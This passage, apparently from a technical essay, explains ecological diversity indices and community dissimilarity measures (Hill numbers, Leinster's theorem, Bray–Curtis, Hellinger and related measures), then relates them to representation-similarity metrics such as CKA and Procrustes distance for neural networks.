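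The general requirement is the replication principle. If k communities of equal size have the same diversity and share no species, pooling them should multiply the diversity by k. Hill numbers satisfy this principle. When the communities have identical abundances, for example, pooling replaces each proportion p with k copies of p/k, so the sum in the formula is multiplied by k × k^(−q) = k^(1−q). Raising this to the power 1/(1−q) gives a factor of exactly k. The Berger–Parker index also satisfies the principle, although Daly and colleagues mistakenly list it among those that fail. The index is the reciprocal of the largest proportion, which pooling divides by k, so the index rises by a factor of k.

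Leinster's lecture slides, *Measuring diversity*, give two examples of what goes wrong when an index doesn't satisfy replication. In the first, an asteroid that kills 90% of a million equally common species lowers Shannon entropy by 17%, while a bird that eats one of the four equally common insect species in a patch of grass lowers it by 21%. In the second, an oil company plans to destroy all life on half of 16 equal islands, each with four equally common species found nowhere else. The entropy of the whole group is ln 64 and that of either half is ln 32, which is 83% of ln 64. The company's lawyer can therefore claim that the plan preserves 83% of the diversity, while the opposing lawyer can claim that it destroys 83%.

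These examples count against entropy only when someone interprets the size of a change. Shannon entropy and the Hill number of order 1 always rank communities in the same order, as do the Gini–Simpson index and the Hill number of order 2, so an ecologist who only wants to know which of two sites is more diverse can use either version. Daly and colleagues report that many ecologists defend the older indices on similar grounds, saying that they only test whether a change is statistically significant. Daly and colleagues reply that significance often has little to do with how large a change is or whether it matters ecologically.

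Jost applied the same reasoning to differences between sites. Ecologists call the average diversity within sites alpha, the diversity of the whole region gamma, and the component due to differences between sites beta. Jost required beta to be independent of alpha, so that the diversity within sites does not by itself make beta high or low.

Subtracting the within-site Gini–Simpson index from the regional one violates this requirement. Take two equally large sites with no species in common. If each has two equally common species, the index is 0.5 within the sites and 0.75 for the region, so beta is 0.25. If each has 100 equally common species, the values are 0.99 and 0.995, so beta is only 0.005 and the sites appear almost identical, even though they still share no species. With Hill numbers, ecologists can instead divide gamma by alpha, which gives 4/2 = 2 for the first pair and 200/100 =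 2 for the second. In both cases, the result is the number of distinct communities in the region.

### Leinster's characterisation theorem

Hill numbers are not the only indices that satisfy the replication principle. The average of species richness and the inverse Simpson concentration also doubles when two distinct copies of a community are pooled. To show that a family of indices is the only reasonable one, a mathematician has to list every property a reasonable index should have and prove that no index outside the family has them all.

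Richard Routledge proved an early result of this kind in 1979. In Leinster's version, an index must be continuous, symmetric and an effective number. If a group of islands share no species, the group's diversity must also equal the diversity due to the islands' relative sizes multiplied by an average of the diversities within them. The theorem specifies the kind of average in advance, which fixes q. It therefore identifies one Hill number at a time and does not justify the choice of average.

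Leinster's later theorem has six hypotheses, none of which mentions q or any kind of average:

- Symmetry. Reordering the list of species leaves the diversity unchanged. This rules out an index that counts the first species on the list twice.
- Absence-invariance. Adding a species with an abundance of zero makes no difference. This rules out counting the names on a surveyor's checklist, whether or not the species are present, although that index meets the other five requirements.
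- Continuity in positive abundances. Small changes in the abundances of the species present cause only small changes in diversity. This rules out counting only those species with a share above 1%, because the count jumps when a species crosses the threshold.
- Normalisation. A community with a single species has a diversity of 1. This rules out Shannon entropy, which is 0 for such a community, and also rules out twice a Hill number.
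- Replication. A group of k equally large islands with the same relative abundances, but no shared species, is k times as diverse as one island. This rules out Shannon entropy plus 1, which satisfies normalisation but rises by only 0.69 when two such islands are pooled.
- Monotonicity. If no species lives on more than one island, replacing an island's community with an equally large one that is at least as diverse cannot lower the diversity of the group. This rules out averaging Hill numbers of different orders.

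The theorem states that an index satisfies all six requirements if and only if it is a Hill number of some order.

The monotonicity requirement is stronger than it may seem. It excludes, for example, the average of richness and the inverse Simpson concentration. Suppose two islands of equal size share no species, and one has 100 equally common species while the other has four. The smaller community scores 4 and the group scores 59.7. If the four species are replaced with six, one with a share of 0.65 and the others with 0.07 each, the island's score rises to 4.12 but the group's falls to 57.4. An agency using this index could therefore improve an island and conclude that the archipelago had become less diverse.

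The proof shows why so few indices meet the requirements. Normalisation and replication together imply that n equally common species have a diversity of n. Monotonicity implies that the diversity of a group of islands depends only on the size and diversity of each island, not on which species live there. Leinster proves that, except in the case of species richness, the rule for combining these sizes and diversities must divide each island's diversity by its relative size and take a power mean of the results (the family of averages that includes the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means). If each species is treated as its own island, with a diversity of 1, the rule gives the average rarity of the species, which is a Hill number.

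The six requirements also allow negative orders, which give more weight to rare species than richness does. At q = −∞, the Hill number is the rarity of the rarest species, which is 10 for community A. Four equally common species have a value of only 4, although most ecologists consider a given set of species most diverse when all are equally common. Leinster shows that adding the requirement that no two-species community has a diversity above 2 excludes all negative orders.

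The result depends on the list of requirements. A species with a share of 1% counts fully towards richness, but a species with a share of zero does not count at all, so richness jumps when the last individual dies, and a stricter continuity requirement would exclude it. Leinster says the list uses the weaker form to keep richness, because it is the most popular index.

Daly and colleagues give a different list. It includes the principle of transfers, which says that moving abundance from a common species to a rarer one, without reversing their ranking, must increase diversity. Richness fails because the number of species stays the same. The Berger–Parker index fails when neither species is the most common. Adding this principle to Leinster's six leaves only the orders strictly between zero and infinity. Daly and colleagues treat the failure of an axiom only as a warning sign, because an index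 may still be useful where that axiom matters less.

### Species that resemble one another

Leinster's own main criticism of the theorem is that it models a community as a list of abundances, which contains no information about what the species are like. A field with ten similar grasses therefore gets the same score as a field with ten very different plants if the abundances match.

Leinster and Cobbold, in *Measuring diversity*, a paper that shares its main title with the lecture, add a table of similarities, Z. The entry Zᵢⱼ runs from 0, when species i and j have nothing in common, to 1, when they are identical. The ordinariness of species i is the expected similarity between one of its members and an individual drawn at random from the whole community:

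(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼpⱼ

A species can be ordinary because it is common or because it resembles common species. Diversity is then the reciprocal of average ordinariness, with q again determining the kind of average:

D_q^Z = (Σᵢ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

If no species resembles any other, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number. For three equally common species, the diversity of order 2 is then 3. If two of the three have a similarity of 0.9, the diversity falls to 1.875.

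The extension allows a new requirement that merging two species should not change the diversity if they are identical and have the same similarities to every other species. The formula satisfies this because both species have the same ordinariness, so their terms add up to the term for the merged species, and merging them does not change the ordinariness of the others. In the example, raising the similarity from 0.9 to 1 lowers the diversity to 1.8, which is also the diversity of two species with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, since 1/(4/9 + 1/9) = 1.8.

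Ordinary Hill numbers violate the requirement because they rise when a taxonomist splits one species into two nearly identical ones, even though nothing at the site has changed. Leinster and Cobbold point out that their measures also work where nobody can say what counts as a species. Their diversity of order 2 is one divided by the expected similarity of two random individuals, so a microbiologist can estimate it by sampling pairs of microbes and comparing them.

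Adding similarity changes which other requirements are reasonable. Suppose again that two of three species are identical. At order 2, equal abundances give a diversity of 1.8, but abundances of 1/4 for each identical species and 1/2 for the distinct one give 2, so the even community is no longer the most diverse. Symmetry also fails, because shuffling the abundances among the species while keeping Z fixed can change the diversity. Daly and colleagues count both results as violations of the standard axioms. But those axioms seemed obvious only because the simpler model treated all species as equally different, so violating them is no reason to reject the new measures.

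The user also has to supply the similarity matrix Z. Leinster and Cobbold allow genetic, functional or any other biologically meaningful similarity, and each leads to a different kind of diversity. For data given as distances d between species, they suggest Z = e^(−ud), where the user chooses the constant u. At u = 0 all species count as identical and the diversity is 1. As u grows, the similarity between distinct species falls towards 0 and the diversity approaches the ordinary Hill number. Leinster's book contains a uniqueness theorem for a broader family that includes these measures, but the theorem assumes that each species already has a value, so it does not determine how similarity should affect that value or which similarities to use.

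### What ecologists still dispute

Many ecologists now accept Hill numbers. Anne Chao, Chun-Huo Chiu and T. C. Hsieh (2012), in *Proposing a Resolution to Debates on Diversity Partitioning*, report that contributors to a 2010 forum in the journal *Ecology* agreed on their use but left three questions about partitioning open. However, according to Daly and colleagues, species richness, the Shannon index and the Simpson index were still the most widely used indices in 2018.

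Ecologists who partition diversity have long disagreed about whether beta should be the ratio of gamma to alpha, as Jost proposed, or the difference between them. In *From metrics to meaning*, Newman and Peres-Neto compare a site that raises a region's diversity from 10 to 20 with one that raises a region's diversity from 20 to 30. Both add 10, but the first doubles the total and the second multiplies it by 1.5. A conservation agency measuring how much each site contributes within one region may prefer differences, while a researcher comparing turnover across regions may prefer ratios.

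Joseph Veech and Thomas Crist disputed Jost's claim of independence, arguing that alpha and beta are statistically dependent however they are calculated. But Jost's requirement allows statistical dependence. If richer sites differ more from one another, for example, a survey would find that alpha and beta are correlated. Jost wanted to exclude formulas that make some combinations of alpha and beta impossible, as the Gini–Simpson difference does.

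Combining the diversities of several sites is also harder when the sites differ in size. Leinster's formula for islands with no shared species averages their diversities with weights proportional to each island's relative size raised to the power q, where q is the order of the index. If two islands hold 80% and 20% of the individuals, their weights are equal at order 0, 80% and 20% at order 1, and about 94% and 6% at order 2. Leinster concedes that this weighting is not an obvious choice before the proof.

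Other critics object to what ecologists conclude from the mathematics. Jost called effective numbers "true diversities", a term that Sönke Hoffmann and Andreas Hoffmann challenged in *Is There a "True" Diversity?* (2008). A sceptic can accept every proof and still reject the word "true". The replication principle is compelling for someone who wants diversity to behave like a count of species. But someone who wants to know how often two random individuals will belong to different species has a good reason to use the Gini–Simpson index, which is exactly that probability. Leinster's theorem shows that anyone who accepts the six requirements must use a Hill number, but it cannot show that every use of the word "diversity" calls for all six.

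Newman and Peres-Neto argue that biodiversity is an essentially contested concept, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's 1950s term for ideas such as democracy that reasonable people continue to disagree about because they value different things. In their example, a biologist must recommend which of two sites to open to development. One site has more species and the other has a more even community, and their profiles cross, so the recommendation depends on q. They think no scientific finding can settle the choice, because it is a judgement about how much rare species matter. They add that the Kunming–Montreal framework, the 2022 international agreement on biodiversity, sets a target for areas of high biodiversity importance but acknowledges that these areas have no single definition.

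In one example, they mistakenly write that the Hill number of order 2 stays near 1 when Jost's continent loses half of its species. It falls from 30 million to 15 million, as does the Hill number of every other order. The error does not affect their main argument, and Leinster agrees that no value of q is right or wrong. The theorem is therefore compatible with the critics' view on this point. The requirements narrow an open-ended collection of indices to a family with one free parameter, q, and the choice of q depends on what the user values.

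Ecologists disagree more over whether the requirements are technical conditions or value judgements. Newman and Peres-Neto class replication as a technical condition that makes an index coherent and interpretable without expressing a value. Yet they acknowledge that accepting it, together with Jost's other criteria, favours the view that diversity should multiply across distinct communities. A user who prefers to add up the contributions of sites therefore has reason to dispute replication too.

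## How did ecologists choose among measures of difference between communities?

A diversity index describes a single community, so comparing two models is closer to measuring how much two communities differ. In 1900, Paul Jaccard published the first measure of how similar the plants of two places are, and ecologists have since added dozens more. Ecologists now test other measures for a flaw found in Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance.

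### Orlóci's paradox

Suppose an ecologist counts the individuals of four species at four sites.

| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 | Species 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Site 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Site 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Site 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Sites 1 and 2 have the same two species in different proportions, while sites 3 and 4 have no species in common. The Euclidean distance is √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 between sites 1 and 2, but only √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2 between sites 3 and 4, so the two sites that share no species appear more alike. László Orlóci described this paradox in 1978, and Legendre and De Cáceres (2013), in *Beta diversity as the variance of community data*, extend it with several sets of counts, including these.

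This happens partly because sites 3 and 4 have few individuals, so their counts can't differ by much. Converting counts to proportions solves the problem for these four sites, where the distances become 0.85 and 1, but not in general. In another of the examples, two sites share both of their species, with counts of 3 and 7 at one site and 7 and 3 at the other. Two further sites have ten species each, all equally common and none shared. With proportions, the distance is 0.57 for the first pair and 0.45 for the second. Two sites that each have k equally common species, none of them shared, are always √(2/k) apart, so they appear more alike the more species they have.

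Euclidean distance also treats shared absence the same as shared presence. A species adds nothing to the distance between two sites if both have five individuals of it, or if neither has any. Legendre and De Cáceres argue that these cases mean different things, because each species tolerates only a limited range of conditions. If a species lives in two lakes, conditions in both are within the range it tolerates, which is evidence that the lakes are alike. Its absence from both is much weaker evidence, because the pH may be too high for it in both lakes, or too high in one and too low in the other.

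Counting joint absences as agreement would also make the result depend on the length of the species list. Suppose two sites share two species, and each has one species that the other lacks. The simple matching coefficient, the proportion of listed species on which the sites agree, is 50% if the list contains only those four species. It rises to 98% if the list also includes 96 species that live at neither site.

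### Measures that avoid the paradox

Let xⱼ and yⱼ be the counts of species j at two sites, and pⱼ and qⱼ its shares of all individuals at each site. For measures that use only presence and absence, let a be the number of species found at both sites, b the number found only at the first, and c the number found only at the second.

- Chord distance: √Σ(xⱼ/‖x‖ − yⱼ/‖y‖)², where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared counts. It is the Euclidean distance after each site's counts have a length of 1.
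- Hellinger distance: √Σ(√pⱼ − √qⱼ)². It is the Euclidean distance between the square roots of the proportions.
- Bray–Curtis dissimilarity: Σ|xⱼ − yⱼ| / Σ(xⱼ + yⱼ). It divides the total difference in counts by the total number of individuals.
- Jaccard dissimilarity: (b + c)/(a + b + c).
- Sørensen dissimilarity: (b + c)/(2a + b + c). Bray–Curtis gives the same value when all counts are 0 or 1.
- Ochiai dissimilarity: 1 − a/√((a + b)(a + c)). When all counts are 0 or 1, the chord and Hellinger distances both equal the square root of twice this value.
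- Beta-sim: min(b, c)/(a + min(b, c)). It is the proportion of the poorer site's species that the richer site lacks, so subtracting it from 1 gives the overlap between the two lists.

The table below applies some of these measures to Orlóci's sites and to two new pairs of sites. In both new pairs, the first site has 90 individuals of one species and 10 of another. The second site has the same counts, but a new species replaces the rare species in one pair and the common species in the other.

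| Measure | Sites 1 and 2 | Sites 3 and 4 | Rare species replaced | Common species replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chord | 1.029 | 1.414 | 0.156 | 1.406 |
| Hellinger | 0.632 | 1.414 | 0.447 | 1.342 |
| Bray–Curtis | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sørensen, Ochiai, beta-sim | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All these measures give sites 3 and 4 the maximum value, which is √2 for the chord and Hellinger distances and 1 for the others. They differ in how much weight they give a rare species. The presence–absence measures give both replacements the same score, while replacing the rare species produces only 11% of the maximum chord distance. The Hellinger distance is between these extremes, at 32% of its maximum. *Can we trust the chord (and the Hellinger) distance?* warns that the two distances have very different properties, although ecologists routinely use both as substitutes for Euclidean distance.

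Patricia Koleff, Kevin Gaston and Jack Lennon reviewed 24 presence–absence measures in 2003. According to Barwell, Isaac and Kunin (2015), in *Measuring β-diversity with species abundance data*, that review found several redundancies and trade-offs, and recommended beta-sim as the best measure overall. It also distinguished narrow-sense measures, which respond only when species replace one another, from broad-sense measures, which also respond when one site has more species. If one site has 100 species and another has only 10 of the same ones, beta-sim is 0, but Sørensen dissimilarity is 0.82 and Jaccard dissimilarity is 0.9. Beta-sim can therefore help an ecologist decide whether the poorer site would add any species to a nature reserve, but it doesn't measure how much poorer that site is.

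### Fourteen properties in four groups

Legendre and De Cáceres checked 16 abundance-based measures for 14 properties. They used algebra for some properties and simulation or test data, such as Orlóci's sites, for others.

| Group | Property | What the measure must do |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | P1 | Never be negative, and be zero between a site and itself |
| Basic | P2 | Give the same value whichever site comes first |
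| Basic | P3 | Rise as the sites' abundances of a species move further apart |
| Basic | P4 | Ignore joint absences, but fall when the sites share another species in equal numbers |
| Basic | P5 | Be largest for sites with no species in common |
| Basic | P6 | Not fall when a site gains species that the other lacks |
| Comparability | P7 | Stay the same when every species column is duplicated |
| Comparability | P8 | Stay the same when the units change, for example from grams to milligrams |
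| Comparability | P9 | Have a fixed maximum |
| Sampling | P10 | Depend on the proportions of species shared, not on how many species each site has |
| Sampling | P11 | Stay the same when all abundances at one site are multiplied by a constant |
| Sampling | P12 | Correct for species that the survey missed |
| Ordination | P13 | Give values, or square roots of values, that can be straight-line distances between points |
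| Ordination | P14 | Equal the Euclidean distance after some transformation of the counts |

Only P1 to P9 are essential on this account. The basic properties follow from what ecologists mean by a difference in species composition, so a measure that lacks one of them can give absurd answers about a single pair of sites. The comparability properties matter once someone compares results from different regions. For example, duplicating every species raises the Euclidean distance between sites 1 and 2 from 4.24 to 6, although the sites differ in the same way as before. (Unlike the replication principle for diversity indices, P7 requires the value to stay the same.)

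The sampling properties are optional because they can hide real differences. A larger plot contains more individuals and more species, so a measure that responds to either can indicate a difference between communities when only the plot sizes differ. But if the plots and the survey effort are equal, a site with twice as many individuals is different, and an ecologist may want the measure to show this. P13 and P14 are useful for ordination, which places sites on a map so that similar ones are close together, but they don't affect the measure's ecological meaning. The list doesn't separately require the triangle inequality, although any measure whose own values meet P13 satisfies it.

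Eleven of the 16 measures have all nine essential properties. Euclidean distance lacks P4, P5, P7, P8 and P9. The chi-square distance, which ecologists use widely because a common ordination method is based on it, lacks only P5. It gives extra weight to species that are rare in the whole dataset, and another test example shows the effect. The species counts at four sites are (1, 2, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 40, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 40). The chi-square distance is 2.21 between the first two sites, which have the same species, and 2.05 between the last two, which share none.

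Legendre and De Cáceres sorted the 16 measures into five types by their properties. The eleven suitable measures make up three of these types:

- The chord and Hellinger distances have both ordination properties and ignore total abundance, but do not correct for missed species.
- Abundance-based versions of the Jaccard, Sørensen and Ochiai measures correct for missed species and ignore total abundance, but lack both ordination properties.
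- Bray–Curtis and five others have neither the correction nor P14, and all but one of the six respond to differences in total abundance.

No measure has all 14 properties, so an ecologist who needs both a correction for missed species and a faithful map must give up one.

The choice among the eleven suitable measures made little difference in the one dataset that Legendre and De Cáceres used to compare them, a survey of fish at 29 sites along the Doubs River in France and Switzerland. They used each measure to calculate how unusual the fish community was at each site, and the resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.905. The comparison left out the five unsuitable measures, so it doesn't show whether those would have ranked the sites differently.

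Transforming the data can also make an unsuitable measure suitable. Dividing each site's counts by the length of its count vector turns Euclidean distance into chord distance, which has all nine essential properties. Ecologists often take logarithms or square roots of the raw counts instead, but Euclidean distance then still lacks the same five properties.

### Twenty-nine measures in simulated communities

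To find out how badly measures violate a requirement, and not only whether they do, Barwell and colleagues tested 29 measures on simulated communities. Of these, 24 used abundance and five used presence and absence. They started with a community of 100 species and 10,000 individuals, changed one thing at a time, and ran each setting 10,000 times. They tested 16 conceptual properties, which concern the true composition of communities, and two sampling properties, which concern the effect of observing only some of the individuals. For properties that are a matter of degree, a measure's score is its typical error, so the ideal score is zero.

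Many of the conceptual properties come from Legendre and De Cáceres, and Barwell and colleagues added others. For example, the difference between the two ends of an environmental gradient should equal the sum of the differences between successive sites. They also turned P5 into two tests, in which replacing every species must produce a larger value than an extreme change in the ranking or the evenness of abundances. Euclidean distance fails the evenness test. Its value for two communities with the same species, one perfectly even and the other almost entirely one species, was about seven times its value for two communities with no species in common.

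Nine of the 29 measures passed every pass-or-fail test. But 13 of the 29 were redundant, meaning that another measure did at least as well on every conceptual and sampling property. Bray–Curtis was among the nine that passed, but it was redundant because Horn's index, which is related to Shannon entropy, matched it on most properties and did better on the rest.

Barwell and colleagues also ranked the measures by the number of tests passed and then by average error, and they acknowledge that this gives the pass-or-fail properties more weight. Eliminating a measure that never does better than a particular rival on the listed properties requires no weights, because anyone who cares only about those properties would prefer the rival. The result still depends on the list, since an eliminated measure may do best on a property that nobody tested.

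The remaining measures involve a trade-off between robustness to undersampling and sensitivity to rare species. Morisita's index, which is related to the Gini–Simpson index, was the most robust when samples of both communities were incomplete, with a typical error of 0.016, compared with 0.149 for beta-sim. It is robust because rare species hardly affect it, so missing them in a survey makes little difference. In the simulation, replacing the rarest species changed Morisita's index by a negligible amount compared with replacing the most common one, while beta-sim changed equally in both cases. Barwell and colleagues recommend Morisita's index when samples are small or shifts among the common species matter most, and beta-sim when rare species matter and the survey is reasonably complete.

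They describe sensitivity to rare species as part of a measure's "personality", along with four other traits on which users may reasonably differ. Two of these are about how the measure responds when one site's species are a subset of the other's. The other two are about how strongly it responds to a change in the species' abundance ranks or evenness, compared with a complete replacement of species. For example, reversing the abundance ranks of all the species produced 95% of the maximum effect on Bray–Curtis, 80% on the Canberra metric, and no effect on the presence–absence measures. All of these responses are valid, and an ecologist has to decide which one suits the question.

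Together, the two reviews distinguish four kinds of property. A measure that fails an essential requirement is unsuitable for any study of differences in species composition. Other requirements apply only to a particular use, such as ordination. Sampling requirements concern whether the value from an incomplete survey is close to the true one, so their importance depends on the data. Personality traits have no correct value, so ecologists use them to choose among measures that meet the requirements.

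The reviews disagree about which properties should be optional. Legendre and De Cáceres make invariance to each site's total abundance optional, whereas Barwell and colleagues want every abundance-based measure to have it. Suppose every species at a site declines by half. The chord distance between the site before and after the decline is zero, while Bray–Curtis dissimilarity is 1/3. Under the stricter list, Bray–Curtis should also be zero. But a conservation agency monitoring the site would probably consider the decline the most important fact, and the chord distance doesn't detect it.

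### When absences are informative

Even the rule against counting joint absences has critics. In *Navigating the multiple meanings of β diversity*, Anderson, Crist and colleagues (2011) agree that the rule suits many studies, including those along environmental gradients. But they argue that joint absences are informative when the question is about species disappearing, as in studies of pollution, predation or invasion.

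Anderson and colleagues use the example of a survey of 75 coral species along ten transects (fixed lines along which divers record corals) in the Tikus Islands of Indonesia. Warm water during the El Niño of 1982–83 bleached the corals, and the average number of species per transect fell from 18 in 1981 to 3.6 in 1983. They measured how much the transects differed from one another in each year by the average distance of a transect from the centre of the group.

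| Measure | Joint absences | Variation in 1981 | Variation in 1983 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | ignored | 47.9 | 63.8 | significant rise |
| Simple matching | counted as agreement | 18.3 | 5.6 | significant fall |
| Raup–Crick | compared with chance | 0.50 | 0.59 | not significant |

With only a few species left on each transect, two transects rarely had the same ones, so variation rose under Jaccard. But most species were now missing from both transects, which simple matching counts as similarity, so variation fell under that measure. The Raup–Crick measure compares the number of species two transects share with the number expected if each transect's species were drawn at random from the regional list. Variation under this measure did not change significantly, which suggests that the rise under Jaccard resulted from having fewer species, not from different species surviving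 in different places.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that ecologists should use several contrasting measures, each matched to a hypothesis, instead of looking for a single best one. Their conclusion supports choosing measures deliberately more than it supports using many of them. The three results are informative together only because ecologists know the properties of each measure. A researcher who didn't know them could report whichever result was most convenient.

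The example also shows that P4 assumes joint absence is ambiguous. This is true in a survey of different habitats, where a species can be missing from two sites for opposite reasons. On a reef where the species was present before the bleaching, it is probably missing for the same reason everywhere. P4 is therefore essential for comparing habitats, but whether it is needed for measuring the effects of a known disturbance depends on the question.

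Using one name for different versions of a measure causes confusion in this literature too. The Canberra metric is one of the eleven measures that Legendre and De Cáceres consider suitable, yet in the coral study it fell after the bleaching, as simple matching did. The version they consider suitable divides by the number of species present at either site and cannot exceed 1. The coral study reports values as high as 15, so it must have used a version without that division.

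### One site at two dates

Most of these measures were designed to compare different places, but ecologists also use them to follow one place over time. Legendre (2019), in *A temporal beta-diversity index to identify sites that have changed*, calculates the dissimilarity between two surveys of the same site and then separates it into losses and gains. For each species, the smaller of the two counts is the part that the surveys have in common. Any excess in the earlier survey is a loss, and any excess in the later survey is a gain. Adding these up over all species gives A for the common part, B for the losses and C for the gains. Bray–Curtis dissimilarity is then

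D = (B + C)/(2A + B + C) = B/(2A + B + C) + C/(2A + B + C)

where the two terms on the right are the contributions of losses and gains.

Suppose the first survey of a site finds species counts of (8, 4, 0). If the second survey finds (4, 4, 4), then A = 8, B = 4 and C = 4, so D is 1/3, with equal contributions from losses and gains. If the second survey instead finds (4, 2, 0), then A = 6, B = 6 and C = 0, so D is again 1/3, but all of it comes from losses. The total D can therefore be the same whether one species partly replaced another or every species present declined. Reversing the order of the surveys turns losses into gains but leaves D unchanged, as P2 (symmetry) requires.

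In the Tikus Islands, losses made up 96% of the average dissimilarity between 1981 and 1983. Presence–absence data showed that species had vanished from the transects, so the change wasn't only a decline in coral cover. Some species returned over the next two years and new ones arrived, but the reefs still hadn't returned to their original composition in 1988, when their dissimilarity from 1981 was about 0.75.

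The method also includes a test for sites that changed exceptionally. For each species separately, the test shuffles the pairs of earlier and later counts among the sites, then recalculates every site's dissimilarity. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large a change could arise by chance, given the changes seen across the whole survey. A site is exceptional if few of its shuffled values are as large as its observed dissimilarity, after a correction for testing many sites at once. The test is designed not to detect changes that affect all sites alike. In simulations, it reliably detected exceptional sites only when they made up less than half of the total.

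An insecticide experiment allows an unusually direct check on the choice of measure, because the researchers knew which communities they had disturbed. They treated eight of twelve ditches with one of four doses, two ditches per dose, and counted 178 kinds of invertebrates. Legendre compared a survey from one week after treatment with a much later one, when the animals had recovered. Bray–Curtis dissimilarity between the two surveys was 0.74 and 0.67 in the two ditches with the highest dose, and 0.41 to 0.46 in the four untreated ditches. The test identified only the two high-dose ditches as having changed exceptionally. It gave the same result with the Ružička, chord, Hellinger and log-chord measures, but identified no ditches with Euclidean distance.

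Legendre's simulations agree with this result. Bray–Curtis and the closely related Ružička measure were the most likely to detect a real change, while Euclidean distance rarely did. This is the best evidence in these studies that the listed properties matter in practice, since the measure that lacked the essential ones also missed a known disturbance. It also shows the limits of judging measures by a general scorecard, because Barwell and colleagues had found Bray–Curtis redundant.

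Euclidean distance is still suitable for other data in the same surveys. Legendre recommends it for environmental variables such as temperature and acidity, after rescaling them to comparable units. The objection to joint absences does not apply to these variables, because two lakes with the same temperature are alike in that respect even if the temperature is zero.

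## Which of the ecologists' requirements carry over to neural representations?

The ecologists' requirements assume that species can be matched from one site to the next. Neurons in one model need not match neurons in another, but both models receive the same prompts. The requirements can therefore carry over if something defined by the prompts takes the place of the species. Nobody appears to have published such a correspondence for CKA or Procrustes distance, so each step below includes its algebra.

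### Patterns as species

Each principal component of a centred matrix has a variance and a unit-length pattern across the prompts. If we treat each pattern as a species and its variance as that species' abundance, each model corresponds to a site, and the three models from the four-prompt example form a small survey.

| | Topic (u1) | Harm (u2) | Question form (u3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
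| Model B | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Rotating or reordering a model's neurons doesn't change its row, because the patterns and variances depend only on XXᵀ, the table of similarities between prompts. The correspondence therefore suits measures that ignore rotation, but it doesn't cover soft matching, which compares individual neurons.

Suppose that two models share their patterns, meaning that each pattern in one model is either identical to a pattern in the other or uncorrelated with all of them. Let λᵢ and μᵢ be the variances of pattern i in the two models, where either can be zero. The overlap between two patterns is then 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so the formula for CKA reduces to

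CKA = Σ λᵢμᵢ / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμᵢ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of abundances. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine, so the ecologists' chord distance is √(2(1 − CKA)).

For Procrustes distance, the singular values of XᵀY are √(λᵢμᵢ). Let pᵢ and qᵢ be the shares of each model's total variance. After both matrices are scaled to a norm of 1, the Procrustes similarity and distance are

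s = Σ √(pᵢqᵢ) and d² = 2 − 2s = Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²

The expression for d² is the square of the Hellinger distance, so normalised Procrustes distance and Hellinger distance are the same number.

Whitening gives every pattern that is present a variance of 1, which turns abundances into presences and absences. If two models share *a* patterns, and *b* patterns occur only in the first and *c* only in the second, CKA after whitening equals the Ochiai similarity, *a*/√((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)).

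Mean squared CCA differs slightly from whitened CKA when the models have different numbers of directions. Kornblith and colleagues divide the sum of squared correlations by the number of directions in the narrower model, which gives a/(a + min(b, c)), or 1 minus beta-sim.

CKA, Procrustes similarity and whitened CKA are therefore one formula with three settings of an exponent r:

similarity = Σ λᵢʳμᵢʳ / √(Σλᵢ²ʳ Σμᵢ²ʳ)

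where the sums cover only patterns that are present. The exponent is 1 for CKA, 1/2 for Procrustes similarity and 0 for whitened CKA. Ecologists know part of this relationship already, since Legendre and De Cáceres note that the Hellinger distance is the chord distance computed on square roots of the species frequencies.

For models A and B, the formula gives 9²ʳ/(9²ʳ + 1), which is 81/82 = 0.988 at r = 1, 9/10 = 0.9 at r = 1/2 and 1/2 = 0.5 at r = 0. These are the scores calculated earlier from the activations. The chord distance (r = 1) is 0.156 and the Hellinger distance (r = 1/2) is 0.447, the same as for the two sites where a new species replaced the rare one, because losing the harm pattern and losing a rare species lead to the same calculation.

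### Effective dimensionality

The correspondence also applies to the diversity of a single site. Applying Hill's formula to the variance shares pᵢ gives a representation's effective dimensionality, which is the number of equally strong directions that would produce the observed spread of variance. Three common summaries of a layer's dimensionality are Hill numbers of different orders.

| Order | Summary of the representation | Formula | Model A |
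|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | rank | number of patterns present | 2 |
| 1 | exponential of spectral entropy | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 1.38 |
| 2 | participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² = 1 / Σpᵢ² | 1.22 |

Rank is rarely informative in practice. Even slight noise gives every direction some variance, so a real layer's rank is usually as large as the number of neurons or prompts allows. Rank can also conflict with the other two summaries. For example, a layer with variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a higher rank than one with three equal shares, but a lower spectral entropy and participation ratio. Two papers that report "effective dimensionality" using different orders can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which of the same two layers has more dimensions.

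Leinster's theorem is about lists of shares, so it applies to variance as well as to species. The equivalent of a group of islands with no species in common is a layer made of blocks of neurons, where neurons in different blocks are uncorrelated. Under the replication principle, a layer made of k such blocks with equal total variance and the same variance shares must have k times the dimensionality of one block. This is reasonable for a quantity meant to count directions. An analyst who also accepts the other five requirements must use a Hill number but can still choose its order.

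Making an exact copy of every neuron in a layer doubles every variance but leaves their shares of the total unchanged, so the effective dimensionality stays the same. Copying only some neurons can change it. If model A gains eight more copies of its harm neuron, the decomposition merges the nine identical neurons into one species with nine times as many individuals. The model's variances become 9 and 9, and its participation ratio rises from 1.22 to 2, although the layer contains no new information.

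Effective dimensionality also affects the comparison of two models. When they share their patterns, CKA can be written as

CKA = Σ pᵢqᵢ × √(PR_X × PR_Y)

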